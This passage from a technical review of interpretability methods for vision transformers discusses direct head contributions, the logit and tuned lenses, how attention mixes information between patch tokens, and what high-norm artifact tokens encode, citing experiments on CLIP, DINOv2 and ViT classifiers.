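Gandelsman and colleagues tested which direct contributions matter by replacing them with their averages over ImageNet images. Doing this for every MLP at once lowered ViT-L/14's accuracy on ImageNet from 75.25% to 74.12%. Replacing the contributions of all but the last four attention layers also had little effect on accuracy, but replacing those four as well reduced it drastically. The early layers and MLPs may still be essential, since the experiment left their effects on later layers in place.

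This concentration in the last layers doesn't occur in every model. Balasubramanian and colleagues replaced the layers' direct contributions one after another, starting from the last. Accuracy soon fell to zero in CLIP and DINOv2. In the models trained on ImageNet, with or without labels, it reached zero only after the contributions of more than half the layers had been replaced. A researcher who examines only the last four layers of an ImageNet-trained model would miss much of what contributes directly to its prediction.

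Gandelsman and colleagues used the TextSpan algorithm to describe CLIP's heads in words. It starts from 3,498 short descriptions, mostly written by ChatGPT, and picks the one along which a head's output varies most across images. It then removes that direction and repeats. The top descriptions for one head in ViT-L were of a semicircular arch, an isosceles triangle and an oval, while those for another were mostly of numbers of people or objects.

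Describing each late head with 60 such directions, and averaging out everything else, kept accuracy at 72.77%. This is weaker evidence for the descriptions than it seems, because the values in a ViT-L head have only 64 entries. The head's output can therefore vary in at most 64 directions, and 60 descriptions cover nearly all of them.

Intervening on the heads gives better evidence. The Waterbirds dataset pastes birds onto land or water backgrounds, and CLIP often misclassifies a waterbird on land. Replacing the outputs of the heads that seemed to encode location with their averages raised ViT-L's accuracy on its worst combination of bird and background from 47.7% to 72.9%. Doing the same to ten randomly chosen heads gave at most 57.7% in five tries. The larger ViT-H improved much less, from 37.2% to 43.3%.

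Adding up each patch's contributions gives a heat map for any caption. On 4,276 ImageNet images with outlined objects, these maps had an average overlap (mean intersection over union) of 54.50 with the correct outlines, compared with 47.47 for the best earlier method tested. However, each contribution belongs to a token entering a late layer, and by then that token has already exchanged information with others. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) states that attention splits into local contributions only if the tokens entering it still hold local content.

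### Why final patch states can go untrained

When only the class token feeds the output, the final patch states don't affect the training loss. Patches still matter in the last layer because the class token uses their keys and values. But the updates that the patches themselves receive from that layer's attention and MLP have no effect on the output. The weights that compute these updates are trained only for their effect on the class token, which passes through the same matrices.

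Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *TraceCLIP*, measured the consequences in CLIP. For each labelled object in COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, they averaged the final states of the patches inside the object's box and compared the result with the category names. ViT-B/16 got 11.3% right. Accuracy rose to 43.1% when they instead used each patch's contribution to the class token in the last layer, which is $c_{i,\ell,h}$ summed over heads. With final patch states, the patch that best matched the object's name lay inside the box only 19.9% of the time, and patches inside the box matched the name slightly less well on average than patches outside it. With the contributions, the best-matching patch lay inside the box 65.7% of the time.

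Liu and colleagues also scored the patch states at each step within the last layer. The attention output that the patches received scored 35.7%. Adding it to the existing patch states lowered the score to 15.1%, and the MLP lowered it to 11.3%. Most of the loss came from the existing states, which scored only 5.2% by themselves. Presumably these states hold information that the class token can use, but along directions that $P$ doesn't map to the right words.

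The class token's attention weights also matter, since the last layer's values scored only 8.4% without them. Reading a patch well in CLIP therefore seems to require following the path its information takes to the class token.

Averaging and attention pooling avoid the problem of untrained outputs because they make the loss depend on every final patch state. Training that scores patches directly, such as by reconstructing masked patches, also avoids it.

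### The logit lens with a classifier

For a classifier, the logit lens takes a state $z_\ell^i$ from any layer, applies the final layer normalisation and multiplies by $E^\top$. The result is a logit for each class, which the researcher can rank or turn into probabilities.

For the class token, this is a close counterpart of the method in language models. For a patch in a class-token model it is a stranger thing to do, because the classifier never received a patch during training. Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig (2023), in *Analyzing Vision Transformers for Image Classification in Class Embedding Space*, tested whether it works anyway. They treated each row of $E$ as the model's prototype of a class and defined a token's class identifiability as

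$$r = 1 - \frac{\text{number of classes ranked above the correct one}}{\text{number of classes}}.$$

A score of 1 means the correct class has the highest logit. With 1,000 classes, a score of 0.9 means 100 classes rank above the correct one, so the average score can make predictions look better than they are. A stricter measure, the identifiability rate, is the percentage of patches that score exactly 1. Random guessing would give 0.1%. The table shows the results for final patch states on five images per ImageNet class.

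| Model | Identifiability rate | Images with at least one patch scoring 1 | Model's own accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 60.73% | 95.58% | 81.71% |
| ViT-B/16 | 67.04% | 97.45% | 85.69% |
| ViT-L/16 | 72.58% | 97.12% | 86.00% |
| ViT-B/16, averaged readout | 52.09% | 98.53% | 84.13% |

Average identifiability rose through the layers for both kinds of token, and varied more among patches than among class tokens. Vilas and colleagues concluded from the third column that even misclassified images keep information about the correct class in some patches. That is probably true, but each image has 49 or 196 patches, so it is easy to find at least one that is correct.

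The averaged model has the lowest rate, although it is the only one of the four whose classifier uses the patches directly. Averaging itself may explain this. Suppose one patch has logits of 2 for "cat", 3 for "dog" and 0 for "sofa", and another has 2, 0 and 3. Neither patch ranks "cat" first, but their average does, with 2 for "cat" and 1.5 for each of the others. Training an averaged model rewards only the average, so the evidence for a class can be spread over many patches without the class ranking first in any of them. Vilas and colleagues suspected that something similar happens inside the model, where they found fewer MLP output directions that matched a class.

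They also found that MLPs influenced patch predictions most in or near the second-to-last layer of the class-token models, but in the last layer of the averaged model. This fits the argument about untrained outputs, since the last MLP's changes to patches affect the output only when the model averages the patches.

The rates above 60% and the 11.3% from CLIP come from experiments that measured different things. Vilas and colleagues counted a patch as correct if it gave the class of the whole image, even if it showed only background. In ViT-B/32, 56.24% of background patches passed this test, compared with 71.91% of patches on the object. Liu and colleagues tested whether patches could be used to identify the particular object they covered, in photographs that often contain several.

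The lens can sometimes separate the objects in an image when applied to a classifier too. When Joseph tried it on a picture of a cat sitting in a toilet, the cat's patches gave "cat" and the toilet's gave "toilet", although the model was trained to give only one label per image. It did less well on another picture, where the centre of a green apple gave "bagel".

The pooling step of a SigLIP-style model needs another adjustment. A researcher can pass a single patch through it, but every head then gives that patch a weight of one, which discards the differences in weight between heads. Those differences mattered a great deal in the CLIP experiment.

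### What the lens has shown about class tokens

Lioubashevski, Schlank and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Beyond the Top-1*, used the lens on the class token of ViT-L/16 to find the layer after which each place in the final ranking stops changing. The top class tended to settle first, then the second, and so on through the fifth. They took this as a sign that the model performs separate tasks in sequence. But they found a similar but weaker order in a language model with random weights. The pattern may therefore come largely from how layers add to the residual stream, and a lens result needs an untrained model as a control before it counts as evidence of learning.

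A more recent use is to compare a model before and after fine-tuning. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned ViT-B/16 on 10,000 images with added blur or noise. Despite the title, these were ordinary corruptions, not attacks designed to fool the model. Training on the strongest blur raised accuracy on new blurred images from 64.9% to 75.3% but barely changed accuracy on noisy ones.

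The researchers then applied the classifier to the class token at each layer. On corrupted images, the correct class reached first place in an earlier layer after fine-tuning, and the effect was larger for blur than for noise. This could mean that the fine-tuned model recognises blurred objects sooner, or that the information was already present and fine-tuning moved it into directions that the classifier can use. The comparison also included only images for which a model ranked the correct class first at some layer, and this set can differ between models.

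### Models without class names

CLIP has no fixed list of classes, so the lens uses captions that the researcher chooses. The researcher applies the final normalisation and $P$ to an intermediate state, then compares the result with each caption's vector. This allows a much larger vocabulary than ImageNet's, but the best match can only be a caption on the researcher's list, so the lens misses any property the list leaves out.

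Intermediate states can be decoded into pictures rather than words. Takatsuki, Joseph and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Vision Transformers*, took an image generator that normally draws a picture from the final output of a 48-layer CLIP encoder and gave it intermediate states instead. The pictures began to resemble the input only around layer 30, whereas earlier work on text encoders had obtained meaningful pictures from the first layer.

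The same approach gave poor pictures for single heads, so Takatsuki and colleagues changed it. They ran the encoder on random noise, pushed one head's output strongly towards its value for a real image, and held all later heads and MLPs at their values for the noise, so that only the head's direct effect could reach the generator. Removing heads whose pictures resembled the input tended to change the encoder's output more, which supports the method. But the generator can add details that aren't in the head's output, and the strong push may change what that output represents.

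DINO learns from images alone, without class names or captions. During training it scores the class token against thousands of learned prototypes, which have no names either. A researcher therefore has to supply the vocabulary. The simplest way is to train a linear probe on labelled images, but the probe can detect only the classes that were labelled.

Balasubramanian and colleagues used CLIP's vocabulary instead. They trained a linear map for each head and MLP so that the mapped contributions would add up to CLIP's vector for the same image. A penalty kept each map close to a rotation, which preserves the relative sizes of different features. They tested the method on DeiT, a classifier whose own class names could serve as a reference. On average, 18.5% of a component's top ten class names matched the reference, compared with 8% when all components shared one map and about 1% expected by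 chance. The labels therefore carry some information, but any single label is more likely to be wrong than right.

A component's contribution can also be studied without describing it in words. Balasubramanian and colleagues used the contributions of selected components, in the model's own space, to search for similar images. For a handbag with a leopard print, searching with the components associated with patterns returned leopards, while searching with those associated with fabric returned other glossy bags. They used CLIP to help choose the components but not to compare the images, so the specialisation must already exist in the model.

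### Do intermediate states share the output's coordinates?

The logit lens assumes that a direction means the same thing in a middle layer as at the output. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (2026) notes that this assumption often fails in language models. There is less reason to expect it to hold in a vision transformer. Many language models link their input and output representations by using the same matrix to embed input tokens and predict output tokens. A vision transformer takes in pixels and outputs classes, so it has no such link.

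The residual stream makes it possible to say exactly what the lens measures. Apart from normalisation constants, the lens at layer $\ell$ gives

$$\frac{1}{\sigma_\ell}\left(z_0^0 + \sum_{k\le\ell}\sum_h a_{k,h}^0 + \sum_{k\le\ell} m_k^0\right)E^\top$$

for the class token. This is the sum of the direct contributions of all layers so far, on a different scale. If "cat" scores low at layer 5, the first five layers have added little along the classifier's "cat" direction. They may still have recorded the cat along other directions, and later layers may convert that record into a "cat" logit. The lens is therefore reliable about what has reached the output's coordinates and silent about the rest.

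Several results suggest that a good deal of information lies outside those coordinates. Vilas and colleagues trained linear probes on ViT-B/32 and found that in some inner layers the probes recovered the class more accurately than the lens did, so the class information was present but outside the coordinates the classifier uses. *Beyond Scalars* (2024) found that the internal organisation of CLIP, DINO and MAE (a model trained to reconstruct hidden patches) changes in two stages, with a break around layer 6 of 12. The pictures that emerged only at layer 30 of 48 suggest the same.

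Vilas and colleagues nevertheless preferred the lens, because a probe can detect information that the model ignores. When they removed patches in order of probe score, the scores didn't predict which patches the model relied on. Their own method did better, but it used gradients to estimate how extra attention to a patch would change the prediction, so the result doesn't show that plain lens scores would have done as well.

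The tuned lens is a compromise between the two. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) introduced it for language models. It gives each layer its own learned matrix $A_\ell$ and shift $b_\ell$, which translate the state before the output layer reads it:

$$p_\ell = \mathrm{softmax}\big((z_\ell A_\ell + b_\ell)\,E^\top\big).$$

The translator is trained to make $p_\ell$ as close as possible to the model's final prediction. In language models, a translator trained for one layer usually works on nearby layers with little loss, so the coordinates seem to change gradually from layer to layer. If a tuned lens works much better than the plain one at some layer of a vision transformer, the plain lens was failing there because that layer's coordinates differ from the final layer's.

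*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out the reverse error, in which a lens trained to match the final output can skip over the intermediate steps a researcher wants to see. *LatentLens* (2026) found that this kind of trained lens was little or no better than the plain lens for image tokens inside a language model.

The tuned lens is also harder to apply to patches. A language model predicts a next word at every token, so the lens has a target at every position. A patch in a class-token model has no prediction of its own. The lens could be trained on the prediction for the whole image, but it would then learn to output "cat" even at patches showing the sofa, wherever context makes this possible. Joseph listed a tuned lens for vision transformers as an open problem in 2024, and for patches the problem includes deciding what the lens should predict.

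## Does a patch token still describe its own patch once attention runs in both directions?

The logit lens, feature maps and many heat maps treat a patch token as a description of its patch. That is accurate at the input, where the token contains only the patch's pixels and position. Each attention layer then adds information from other tokens, and no mask limits which ones.

### Counting the paths

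Take a model with $N$ tokens and $L$ attention layers. A position path lists which token holds a piece of information after each layer, from one input token to the token that feeds the output. Between the start and the end there are $L-1$ positions to choose. Without a mask, each can be any of the $N$ tokens, which gives

$$P_{\text{no mask}} = N^{L-1}.$$

Under a causal mask, information can only stay where it is or move to a later token. The number of paths from the first token to the last is then

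$$P_{\text{causal}} = \binom{N+L-2}{L-1}.$$

With 197 tokens and three layers, there are 197² = 38,809 paths without a mask and 198 × 197 / 2 = 19,503 with one. When $N$ is much larger than $L$, the ratio of unmasked to masked paths is close to $(L-1)!$, which grows very quickly with depth.

| Attention layers | Paths without a mask | Causal paths, first token to last | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 197 | 197 | 1 |
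| 3 | 38,809 | 19,503 | 2 |
| 6 | 297 billion | 2.6 billion | 114 |
| 12 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 5.7 × 10¹⁷ | 30 million |

With causal attention, more paths lead from the first token to the last than between any other pair. In a three-layer causal model, only 4,851 paths lead from the 100th token to the last, and none lead from the last to the first. Without a mask, every pair of tokens has 38,809. Information could take any of these paths, but most probably carry very little because the attention weights along them are small.

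Because of the mask in a language model, if two prompts differ only in the fifth token, the first four tokens have identical states in every layer. A researcher can therefore see where a difference enters, and the order of the words helps to separate the steps of a computation. In a vision transformer, changing one patch can alter all 197 tokens after a single layer. Two patches can also pass information back and forth, so only the order of the layers separates earlier steps from later ones. Replacing one patch token in a middle layer may bring in information about parts of the image that the researcher didn't mean to swap, which also makes automated circuit discovery harder.

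### What ordinary patches pick up

Vilas and colleagues tested whether patches depend on one another by setting all attention between different patches in ViT-B/32 to zero. The share of final patch states in which the correct class ranked first fell from 60.73% to 0.12%, about the level of random guessing. Cutting the attention between patches and the class token left the share unchanged, which suggests that the drop didn't happen simply because changing the attention broke the model.

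In a gentler test, they removed the object's patches from the input. The share for background patches fell from 56.24% to 38.68%, so these patches had been getting some of their class information from the object. The remaining 38.68% presumably reflects the scene, since grassland alone makes "zebra" more likely. When they removed the background instead, the share for object patches fell from 71.91% to 44.70%.

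A more direct test keeps a patch's pixels the same and changes what surrounds them. In *Object Context Leaves a Halo*, Kumar and Jain (2026) ran DINOv2 on 900 photographs and on crops cut along patch borders, then measured the cosine distance between each patch's state in the photograph and its state in the crop. In the sixth of the small model's 12 layers, the distance averaged 0.310 for background within 4 to 16 pixels of an object and 0.228 for background at least 64 pixels away. In networks with random weights it was 0.01 to 0.02, so the sensitivity to surroundings comes from training.

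The crop also changes a patch's place in the grid, and objects tend to be near the centre of photographs. When Kumar and Jain compared patches at the same place in the image, the extra change near objects disappeared in the standard models but remained in the models with registers, at 8% for the small model and 20% for the base one. Nearly all of it was within 16 pixels of the object, just over the width of one 14-pixel patch, and the closest patches may have contained a few of the object's own pixels. Ordinary tokens therefore respond to their surroundings, but these results give little evidence that an object strongly affects distant background.

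Patch tokens also contain information about which patches belong to the same object. In *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?* (2025), Li, Salehi and colleagues trained a probe to detect this from pairs of patch tokens. It was right 90.2% of the time on DINOv2-Large, compared with 72.6% for always answering "different". Accuracy was highest about three quarters of the way through the model.

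This signal weakens with distance. Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, fitted the probability that a probe links two patches of the same object, $d$ patches apart, with

$$P(d) = a\,e^{-d/\lambda} + c.$$

For DINOv3, $\lambda$ was about 5.5 patches and $c$ about 0.43. The probability fell from 0.69 for the nearest pairs to 0.44 for pairs more than 15 patches apart. Some decline is expected because neighbouring patches look alike even before any mixing. The part that didn't fade with distance seemed to track the object's class, because the probe was worse at separating two objects of the same class than two of different classes. A token from a dog's ear may therefore help identify distant patches as "dog" without showing whether they belong to the same dog.

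The class token is another route, because it gathers information from the whole image and patches can attend to it. Ma, Garg and Lucey (2026), in *Vision Transformers Need Separated Local and Global Information Processing*, analysed a simplified model without MLPs or layer normalisation, in which the class token's direction stays fixed. If every patch gives the class token a weight of at least $\varepsilon$, each layer multiplies the largest relative difference between a patch and the class token by at most $1-\varepsilon/2$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, at most 54% of the difference remains after 12 layers. Real models can behave differently, as the ViT-B/32 result shows.

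### Local and global features

A single patch token can contain both local and global information. An SAE feature named "dog" might respond to a bit of fur or to the whole animal, and the images that activate it most may not show which. In *Beyond Semantics*, Ro, Choi and Kim (2026) therefore sorted CLIP's features by information scope, or how much of the image a feature draws on.

They took two crops of each image, one shifted diagonally by a single patch. In ViT-B/16, the crops share 13 by 13 patches with identical pixels but different grid positions and slightly different surroundings. For each crop, they turned a feature's activations on the shared patches into a map that sums to one. The earth mover's distance (EMD) between the two maps is the average distance that activation must travel to turn one into the other. The contextual dependency score (CDS) of feature $j$ averages this over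 the five images that activate it most and divides by the grid's diagonal $D$:

$$\mathrm{CDS}_j = \frac{1}{5D}\sum_{m=1}^{5}\mathrm{EMD}\!\left(M_{j,1}^{(m)},\,M_{j,2}^{(m)}\right).$$

Here $D$ is 13√2, or 18.4 patches, so a score of 0.14 means the activation moved 2.6 patches on average even though the patches hadn't changed. Most features scored close to zero, with smaller clusters at higher values. Ro and colleagues set a threshold between the two groups for each model.

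| CLIP model | Threshold | Average movement at threshold | Local features | Global features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 0.14 | 2.6 patches | 17,329 | 7,247 (29%) |
| ViT-L/14 | 0.20 | 4.2 patches | 27,887 | 4,881 (15%) |
| ViT-L/14, 336 pixels | 0.13 | 4.2 patches | 22,323 | 10,445 (32%) |

The global features were concentrated in artifact tokens, a few patch tokens that have very large norms and have lost much of their local content. In ViT-B/16, the average activation of the local features was 31.5 on ordinary patches and 10.4 on artifact tokens, while that of the global features was 1.7 on ordinary patches and 83.5 on artifact tokens.

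Removing the local set from ViT-B/16's patch tokens lowered a linear probe's score at segmentation, which labels every pixel, from 25.87 to 11.65. Removing the global set left it at 26.02. This fits the idea that local features carry spatial detail, although the local sets are two to six times larger, so removing them also takes out more. The classification results were less clear. In the 336-pixel model, the probe's accuracy rose from 80.69% to 82.89% when the local features were removed, and to 82.11% when the global ones were.

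The score measures whether a feature stays in place, which isn't quite the same as how much of the image it uses. A feature that depends on a whole face but always fires on the nose would count as local. The CLIP features also came from final patch states, which have no effect on CLIP's training loss. But Ro and colleagues saw a similar split in DINOv2, SigLIP 2 and DeiT-III. For base-sized DINOv2 and DeiT-III, they used layers before the last.

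### Types of attention head

Attention heads move information between patches, so what they attend to in each layer shows how far information can spread. In *Teaching Matters*, Walmer, Suri and colleagues (2022) compared ViT-B/16 models trained in six ways. They averaged attention maps over 5,000 images after shifting each map to centre the attending patch. Some local heads attended almost entirely to their own patch, others to a neighbourhood around it or to a strip along its row or column. Every model also had offset heads, which attend to a neighbour in a fixed direction. These can detect that an eye is above a beak, and not just near it as a head that attends to a whole neighbourhood can.

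They also measured each head's average attention distance,

$$d = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\sum_{j} A_{ij}\,\lVert p_i-p_j\rVert,$$

where $p_i$ is the position of patch $i$ and the sums run over patches. All six models had many global heads in the first layers, followed by shorter distances around layers 3 to 6. Distances then rose again in four models but stayed lower in the two trained to reconstruct hidden patches. The common picture of a model that starts local and gradually becomes global is therefore too simple.

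Distance also misses heads that group patches by object. *Finding Distributed Object-Centric Properties in Self-Supervised Transformers* (Rawlekar, Swain and colleagues, 2026) clustered DINO's heads by how similar the patches' queries, keys and values were within each head, and took the cluster with the most last-layer heads as the object-centred one. That cluster included many heads from layers 8 to 10 but left out four of the 12 in the last layer. Choosing it this way assumes that the last layer has many object-centred heads. Using the cluster improved an existing method for finding objects by 3.6 to 12.4 percentage points, which is better evidence that its heads track objects.

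### Judging whether two objects are the same

In *Beyond the Doors of Perception*, Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues (2024) studied how a model compares two objects, and defined attention as local or global by whether it stays within an object. They fine-tuned CLIP's ViT-B/16 to judge whether two simple objects matched in both colour and shape. Each object fitted exactly into four patches, so they could treat its tokens much like words. To score a head, they measured the share of attention that each object's patches sent outside that object, excluding the class token, and took the higher of the two shares. By this score, a head that links opposite ends of a large object would be local, even though it attends over a long distance.

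Local heads dominated the first half of the model. Attention within objects peaked in layer 3 and attention between the two objects in layer 6. After that, the objects' patches attended almost entirely to background patches. Lepori and colleagues described this as a perceptual stage, which builds a description of each object, followed by a relational stage, which compares them. In a harder task, the model had to decide whether two pairs showed the same relation, so two mismatched pairs counted as "same". Attention within pairs peaked in layer 5 and attention between pairs later.

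Attention patterns don't show what information moved, so the researchers also intervened on the tokens. They found separate subspaces for colour and shape. In early layers, inserting one object's colour into another's tokens could change the answer without affecting shape, but from layer 5 on, these swaps worked no better than chance. In the harder task, a linear probe could detect whether a pair matched from layer 5 to the end. Adding the probe's "same" or "different" direction to the pair's tokens reliably changed the model's judgement of the pair only in layer 5. In later layers, the model no longer seemed to depend on this information in the pair's tokens, though it was still there.

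A model trained from scratch on the simpler task didn't develop these two stages and reached 76.5% test accuracy. Adding a training loss that rewarded the staged attention pattern raised accuracy to 93.9%, but a loss that only separated colour from shape raised it to 94.6%. On the harder task, the from-scratch model stayed at chance until both losses were used together, which raised its accuracy to 94.1%. The stages therefore help, but simple comparisons don't seem to require training that enforces them.

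### What a heat map can locate

A map of where a feature fires shows which tokens contain it, but the evidence for it may come from other patches. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, describe a CLIP feature they named "Despair". It fired most strongly on a patch of floor, but tracing the activation back to the input pointed to spilled pills elsewhere in the picture. The feature fired only when a frowning face was also present.

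To test such traces, Han and colleagues started from a blank image and added patches in order of importance. Patches chosen by tracing restored a feature's activation better than the patches where it had fired most strongly. They also checked 100 features per layer by hand. Mismatches between where a feature fired and what caused it were rare before layer 9 and reached about 14% in layer 22 of 24. The sample is small and the judgements are subjective, but most features, even in late layers, seem to fire near the patches that cause them to fire.

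Maps of class scores can go wrong more systematically. Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli (2026), in *The Explainability Illusion*, applied the logit lens to patches and found that the object's patches scored higher on average than the background in 98.4% of images for a ViT-B/16 classifier, but in only 2.0% for CLIP's ViT-B/16. Two DeiT classifiers of different sizes scored 92.2% and 1.4%, so the type of training alone doesn't determine whether the maps are correct. A patch affects the class token only through value and output matrices, which can reverse a direction's sign, so an object patch that scores low for "cat" can still push the class token towards "cat". Schaffer and colleagues proved for a small transformer that different weights can produce the same optimal classifier, with some giving correct maps and others inverted ones.

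In *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, Shi, Yu and Yang (2026) instead found that the patch most similar to the class token lay inside the object's box in 42.7% of images for a vision transformer and 68.4% for a convolutional network. This doesn't contradict the 98.4%, since a few background patches can have the highest scores even when the object's patches score higher on average. Limiting attention to small windows in every layer of a smaller model raised the share of images where the top patch was inside the box from 50.1% to 59.8%, but lowered classification accuracy from 72.3% to 63.9%. Mixing information between distant patches therefore helps classification but makes the maps harder to read.

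Shi and colleagues then masked patches in the input image. Accuracy didn't fall when they masked the half most similar to the class token, but it fell sharply when they masked the least similar patches. The map had therefore highlighted patches the classifier didn't need. Masking is a useful check on any such map because it changes the pixels before attention mixes information between patches.

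## What are artifact tokens, and what information do they hold?

Most patch tokens still hold some information about their own patch late in the model, but artifact tokens lose most of it. Darcet, Oquab and colleagues gave the first systematic description of artifact tokens in *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023). They had noticed that a method for finding objects without labels worked well on DINO but gave disappointing results on its successor, DINOv2. DINOv2's attention maps also had bright spots on empty parts of the background.

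### How to recognise them

The bright spots coincided with tokens of unusually large norm. In DINOv2-giant, which has 40 layers and 1.1 billion parameters, most patch tokens have an output norm below 100, but a small separate group lies far above that. Darcet and colleagues set the cutoff at 150 and found that 2.37% of patch tokens exceeded it, or about six in an image of 256 patches. The high norms emerged around layer 15 and only after about a third of training. Of the six model sizes they compared, only the three largest (Large, Huge and giant) had such tokens.

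Darcet and colleagues tested whether artifact tokens occur where an image repeats itself by comparing each patch with its four neighbours straight after the input matrix, before attention mixed information between patches. The patches that later became artifact tokens resembled their neighbours much more closely than other patches did. The researchers proposed that large models learn to recognise patches with redundant content and reuse those tokens to store and process information about the whole image.

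Position in the image, as well as redundant content, affects where artifact tokens appear. They were more common near the borders, and at some grid positions more than 20% of tokens had high norms. The researchers attributed this to photographers' tendency to put the object in the middle. In the original DINOv2, the affected positions also formed vertical stripes, which matched a flaw in the training software. It shrank the position vectors from a 16 by 16 grid to a 7 by 7 grid without smoothing them first. The stripes disappeared when the researchers added smoothing.

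Whether a patch becomes an artifact token also depends on its surroundings. Ro and colleagues used their pairs of crops, shifted by a single patch, to test whether CLIP's artifact tokens stay on the same patches. In ViT-B/16, the class token's attention to artifact tokens moved by an average of 5.4 patches between crops, compared with 2.5 for its attention to ordinary tokens. In ViT-L/14, the figures were 4.4 and 1.3. Some of the gap arises because attention concentrated on a few tokens always moves in larger jumps. But the patches shared by both crops had identical pixels, so a patch's content alone can't determine whether it becomes an artifact token. In a clear sky, many patches are equally suitable, and a small change at the edge of the image may be enough to change which ones become artifact tokens.

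The cut-off of 150 applies only to the model it was chosen for. Ro and colleagues used 60 for CLIP's ViT-B/16 and 100 for ViT-L/14. The layer where norms are measured also matters. Ma and colleagues identified background patches in DINOv2-Large that received more of the class token's final attention than any patch on an object. After the second-to-last layer, these patches had an average norm of 523, compared with 57 for object patches and 54 for other background patches. The last layer reduced norms sharply, so a map of the final norms could miss tokens that stood out one layer earlier.

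Some researchers instead select a fixed share of tokens, such as the 2% with the highest norms. This makes models easier to compare, but it selects tokens even in a model that has no artifacts.

### What probes find in them

Darcet and colleagues trained two linear probes on DINOv2-giant to test how much local information its tokens hold. The first predicted a token's position in the grid. It was right for 41.7% of ordinary tokens and 22.8% of artifact tokens, with average errors of 0.79 and 5.09 patches, respectively. The second reconstructed the patch's pixels, with an error of 18.38 for ordinary tokens and 25.23 for artifact tokens.

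Artifact tokens have therefore lost much of their local information, but the probes don't show that they have lost all of it. The probe's 22.8% accuracy in predicting their position is far above the 0.4% expected from guessing at random among 256 positions. Some of that accuracy may come from artifact tokens appearing more often at certain positions, a pattern the probe can learn even if a token holds no information about its own position.

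The researchers tested for global information by training a classifier on one token from each image and comparing the results with those for the class token.

| Images to classify | Ordinary patch token | Artifact token | Class token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft models | 17.1% | 79.1% | 87.3% |
| Car models | 10.8% | 85.2% | 91.5% |
| Bird species | 18.6% | 84.9% | 91.3% |
| Caltech-101 objects | 73.2% | 97.6% | 96.9% |
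| ImageNet | 65.8% | 69.0% | 86.0% |

An artifact token usually comes from the sky or the runway, whereas a random ordinary token may come from the aircraft itself. Yet the type of aircraft can be identified far more often from the artifact token, so attention must have brought that information from elsewhere in the image. On ImageNet the advantage is surprisingly small, at 3.2 percentage points. Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026) repeated the ImageNet test in *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* and found a much larger advantage, with 50.0% for ordinary tokens and 68.3% for artifact tokens.

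### Nearly the same vector in every image

*SINDER* (Wang, Zhang and Salzmann, 2024) reached a very different conclusion about the same model. On 500 ImageNet photographs, DINOv2-giant's artifact tokens had an average norm of 434.0, compared with 57.6 for ordinary tokens. Artifact tokens within an image pointed in almost the same direction, with an average angle of 3.1 degrees between them, versus 72.8 degrees between all patch tokens. The average artifact tokens of different images were only 5.5 degrees apart.

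Wang and colleagues also predicted the direction of artifact tokens without any images. They approximated each layer by a matrix, as if the model had only one token, and multiplied the matrices together. The direction that this product stretches most was very close to the observed one after layer 20. This fits the finding in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) that particular neurons create the high norms. Wang and colleagues concluded that artifact tokens contain essentially no information about the input, local or global.

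That conclusion can't be right as it stands. If the tokens were the same for every image, a classifier that used them could do no better than chance at naming aircraft. The angles are also less restrictive than they seem, because the vectors are so long. Two vectors of norm 434 that are 5.5 degrees apart differ by

$$2 \times 434 \times \sin(2.75^\circ) \approx 42,$$

which is almost three quarters of the entire norm of an ordinary token. That leaves plenty of room for information about the image.

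Lappe and Giese (2025), in *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features*, explained how the two sets of results fit together. They studied the version of DINOv2-giant trained with registers, in which a register token has the high norm instead of patch tokens. This register's states had an average cosine similarity of 0.9989 between images (an angle of 2.7 degrees). But a few very large entries dominated the vector and therefore the similarity, and the layer normalisation before attention shrank those entries.

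The cosine similarity of two vectors $u$ and $v$ is

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{\sum_k u_k v_k}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert},$$

so an entry counts in proportion to its size in both vectors. As a toy example, take a token with four entries. The first two are huge and constant, and the last two depend on the image. Suppose the layer normalisation has learned a scale of 0.01 for the first two entries and 1 for the others, with no shift.

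| Stage | Image 1 | Image 2 | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original token | (100, −100, 3, −3) | (100, −100, −3, 3) | 0.998 |
| After dividing by the standard deviation, 70.7 | (1.414, −1.414, 0.042, −0.042) | (1.414, −1.414, −0.042, 0.042) | 0.998 |
| After the learned scale | (0.014, −0.014, 0.042, −0.042) | (0.014, −0.014, −0.042, 0.042) | −0.80 |

The image-dependent parts of the two tokens are exactly opposite, but the cosine similarity barely reflects this until the last step, the learned scale, which can multiply each entry by a different factor. Dividing by the standard deviation shrinks every entry by the same factor, so it leaves the cosine similarity unchanged. The matrices that compute keys and values can also give the huge entries little or no weight, and so can a linear probe. This is why Darcet and colleagues, who used probes, found information that Wang and colleagues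 missed when they measured angles.

The explanation shows that the information can reach attention, but not that it arrives at full strength. An artifact token with a norm of 434 has a standard deviation about 7.5 times that of an ordinary token, so layer normalisation shrinks its image-dependent part by that much more. The learned scale or the next matrices would have to amplify that part for it to have much effect.

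*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that in the ViT-L versions of CLIP and DINOv2, fewer than four entries were far larger than the rest, and their values hardly changed from image to image. Setting the two largest to zero in CLIP significantly lowered its accuracy on ImageNet, but setting them to their average values made almost no difference. CLIP's accuracy therefore depends on these entries, but not on their varying with the image.

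Comparing raw tokens by cosine similarity, or colouring patches by their main directions of variation, mostly shows this constant part. Applying the next layer's normalisation first shows more accurately what attention receives. Whether artifacts are visible can also depend on the choice between keys, queries and values. In OpenCLIP, an openly available version of CLIP, Darcet and colleagues saw the artifacts in maps of the keys and queries but not in maps of the values.

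### Do other models behave the same way?

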